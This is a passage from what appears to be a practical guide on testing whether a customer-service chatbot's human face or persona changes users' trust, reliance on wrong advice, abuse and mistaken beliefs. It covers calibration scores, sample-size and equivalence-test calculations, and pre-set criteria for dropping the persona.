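To measure how often users abuse the assistant, testers should compare the share of chats that contain abuse with the share for the same assistant without a face. The people who label the messages shouldn't know which picture the user saw, so someone should remove the assistant's name from the transcripts first.

### A measure of calibration

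To find out what users do with advice, the company has to know which advice was right. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then answer again. A person who already agreed with the advice hasn't relied on it, so *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts only cases where the advice conflicts with the person's first answer.

Suppose a shop tests three pictures with 100 volunteers each. They answer yes-or-no questions about invented orders, such as whether a customer can return opened headphones. The assistant contradicts each volunteer four times, and is right three times and wrong once. The calibration score is the rate of following right advice minus the rate of following wrong advice. All the figures in this table are invented:

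| Picture | Right advice followed (of 300) | Wrong advice followed (of 100) | Calibration score | Correct final answers (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a woman | 270 (90%) | 70 (70%) | 20 points | 300 |
| Company logo | 246 (82%) | 40 (40%) | 42 points | 306 |
| Drawn parcel | 180 (60%) | 18 (18%) | 42 points | 262 |

People followed the chatbot's advice most often when it had the photograph, so the photograph would probably score highest on a trust questionnaire. But they accepted 30 more wrong answers with the photograph than with the logo. This is hard to see in the number of correct final answers, because they also accepted 24 more right answers. If a customer who rejects good advice has to make a phone call, and one who accepts bad advice loses a refund, the logo is clearly better.

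The score is 100 if people followed all the right advice and none of the wrong advice, and 0 if they followed both equally often, for example by accepting everything or accepting nothing. The logo and the parcel have the same score, but people who saw the parcel ignored a lot of the right advice, so the company should always also check how often people followed each kind of advice.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) gives real figures of this kind, from a study without avatars. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall advice, while others also saw separate assessments of the photos and the specifications, with explanations. The fuller display raised the rate of following right advice from 67.8% to 77.4%, and of following wrong advice from 56.2% to 64.6%. The calibration score, which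 is the difference between the two rates, barely changed, from 11.6 to 12.8 points. People who saw the fuller display agreed with the AI more often but were hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. A friendly face could plausibly have the same effect.

A company shouldn't give real customers wrong advice on purpose. Volunteers can agree beforehand to a test in which some answers may be false, and see the correct ones afterwards, as Jones's participants did.

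### How many people a test needs

The simplest test compares two versions of the assistant, one with the photograph and one with a logo. The name, label, greeting and answers stay the same, and the software assigns each user to a version at random. Random assignment matters because if the photograph appeared on the complaints page and the logo on the delivery page, the company would mostly be comparing angry customers with calm ones.

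The number of people the test needs depends on how small a difference the company wants to detect. Researchers express this difference in standard deviations, the usual measure of how much individual scores vary, and call it the standardised difference, *d*. If satisfaction scores have a standard deviation of one star, *d* = 0.2 is a difference of a fifth of a star.

Two conventions complete the calculation. A 5% significance level means that if the pictures really have the same effect, the test will wrongly report a difference one time in 20. Power of 80% means that if there really is a difference of size *d*, the test will detect it four times in five. The numbers that correspond to these choices are 1.96 and 0.84, and the formula is:

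people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*² ≈ 15.7 ÷ *d*²

For *d* = 0.2, this is 15.7 ÷ 0.04, or about 393 people per group. Halving the difference to 0.1 quadruples the number to about 1,570. Mistaken beliefs are measured as a percentage of users, so they need a different calculation. To detect a rise from 2% to 5% in the share of users who think an employee is answering, the company needs about 585 people per group.

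The formula can also be rearranged to give the smallest difference a published study could reliably detect. For the larger well-being study by Helme-Guizon and colleagues, with about 237 people per group, this was about 0.26. For the bank chatbot experiment published as *Rethinking feminized service bots* (2024), it was about 0.17, assuming the 1,064 participants were split equally between the two appearances.

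*The Interplay of Gender and Anthropomorphism in AI Avatar Design* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight avatar conditions with 14 participants in Hong Kong. Seven people used a female financial assistant and seven a male one, each at four levels of human likeness, starting with no avatar. With seven people per group, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 1.5 standard deviations, which is slightly too low for groups this small. That is nearly as large as the height difference between men and women, and any plausible effect of an avatar's gender would be much smaller.

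Chen and colleagues found no significant effect of gender, but they warn that their sample was small, and their data can't support their conclusion that gender has minimal impact in professional settings. They also conclude that human likeness plays a significant role in shaping trust, although trust ratings didn't change significantly across the four levels of human likeness in either group. Everyone saw the levels in the same order, so practice or boredom could explain the changes they found in other ratings.

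The interviews are more useful. One participant expected a human-looking assistant to perform more like real customer service and was frustrated when it didn't. Another felt "a bit emotionally detached" from the most realistic avatar. Fourteen participants are enough to suggest questions for a larger test.

### What "no significant difference" means

When a test finds no significant difference between two pictures, they may have the same effect, or the test may have been too small to detect a real difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them relied on a non-significant result. Mishra and colleagues were more careful. They calculated the smallest effects their experiment could reliably detect, and treated undetected effects as possibly real but probably smaller than that.

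An equivalence test addresses the question directly. No test can prove that a difference is exactly zero, but it can rule out a difference large enough to matter. The company proceeds as follows:

1. Before collecting data, it decides on the smallest difference it would care about, such as 0.2 in either direction.
2. It tests whether the data rule out a difference of −0.2 or lower.
3. It tests whether they also rule out a difference of +0.2 or higher.
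4. If both tests succeed, it treats the two versions as equivalent for its purposes.

The company can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely between −0.2 and +0.2. Suppose the photograph scores 0.05 higher than the logo. With 500 people per group, the interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.15, so the pictures are equivalent. With 50 per group, it runs from about −0.28 to 0.38. Neither result is statistically significant, but with the smaller test the company can't rule out a difference larger than 0.2 in either direction.

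Lakens calculates that this test needs 429 people per group for 80% power if there is truly no difference, slightly more than the 393 needed to detect a difference. The well-being study had 237 per group, so its interval extends about 0.15 either side of the result, and the two chatbots would pass only if their scores differed by less than about 0.05. The trust game result from Schimmelpfennig and colleagues passes easily.

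When testing for harm, the company usually cares only about an increase. If it wants to replace a logo with a photograph, it needs to show that the photograph doesn't raise the number of mistaken users by more than a stated margin.

### Other differences between pictures

Random assignment makes the groups of users comparable, but the people in the pictures may still differ in ethnicity, as well as in age, expression and attractiveness. In *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of avatars for AI job interviews, Black avatars scored 5.64 for cognitive trust and White ones 5.28, while the avatar's sex made no significant difference. A company that compared a Black woman with a White man could easily mistake an effect of race for one of gender.

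In *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), people saw eight versions of a robot's face and said how much they would invest with each in a trust game. The size and shape of the eyes affected both the trust ratings and the amounts people would invest. Among faces with round eyes, people trusted those with small eyes more.

A chatbot's name and picture can affect people differently. In a text-only experiment with 1,157 people, *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* found no detectable effect of calling an AI manager female or male, whereas pictures did shift people's evaluations. A company that wants to know how the name "Sophie" affects people should therefore test it without a face.

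One photograph per version is enough if the company only has to choose between this photograph and its logo. To learn how women's faces affect customers in general, it needs photographs of perhaps ten or twenty women and as many men, matched for age and expression. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that the analysis must then treat the pictures as a sample, just as it treats the participants. Recruiting more users doesn't make up for having too few pictures, and it makes false alarms more likely, because with enough people the effect of even a trivial quirk in one photograph becomes statistically significant.

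### Testing after launch

A new face may attract attention for a week and then go unnoticed, so a test should cover repeated use. Araujo and Bol, in *From speaking like a person to being personal*, followed 179 people over several conversations because most research covers only one. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a randomised experiment with 981 people for four weeks, a sensible length for a company's own test. Trust can also change during that time. Jones's participants relied heavily on the AI from the start, and relied on it less only when they saw evidence that it was wrong.

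Each customer should therefore see the same picture for the whole test, and the company should compare first visits with later ones. It should also count the customers who don't come back, because if the photograph drives angry people away, those who remain will look more satisfied than the original group.

Staff can check a random sample of answers from real chats and see what customers did after the wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) records whether people agreed with a chatbot and whether its answer was correct, and treats general trust in chatbots as a separate variable. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) looks for signs of over-reliance in people's actions, including copying and pasting. For a shop, a similar sign might be a customer who acts on an answer about refunds without opening the linked policy. This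 would only hint at over-reliance, since the answer may have been right. The company should repeat the main tests whenever its supplier changes the language model, because the same face will then accompany different answers.

### Results that should end the persona

The company should write down its limits before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to explain away a bad one. It should drop the persona if, compared with a plain logo:

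- more users take the assistant for an employee, and a clearer label doesn't fix this
- users follow more wrong advice, and the extra right advice they follow doesn't make up for the harm
- users reveal more sensitive information that the service doesn't need
- the assistant attracts more abuse, particularly if employees have to read it
- an equivalence test rules out any worthwhile gain in satisfaction or in problems solved

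An average can hide a problem among the people most likely to be misled, such as older customers on phones. The company should choose a few such groups in advance and recruit enough people in each, because searching through dozens of groups will produce false alarms. It also shouldn't check the results every day and stop as soon as the photograph is ahead, since a chance lead often disappears. Evidence of serious harm, however, is a good reason to stop early. If Sophie tells even one customer that it is a real person, the company should take the chatbot offline and correct the fault without waiting for the full sample.
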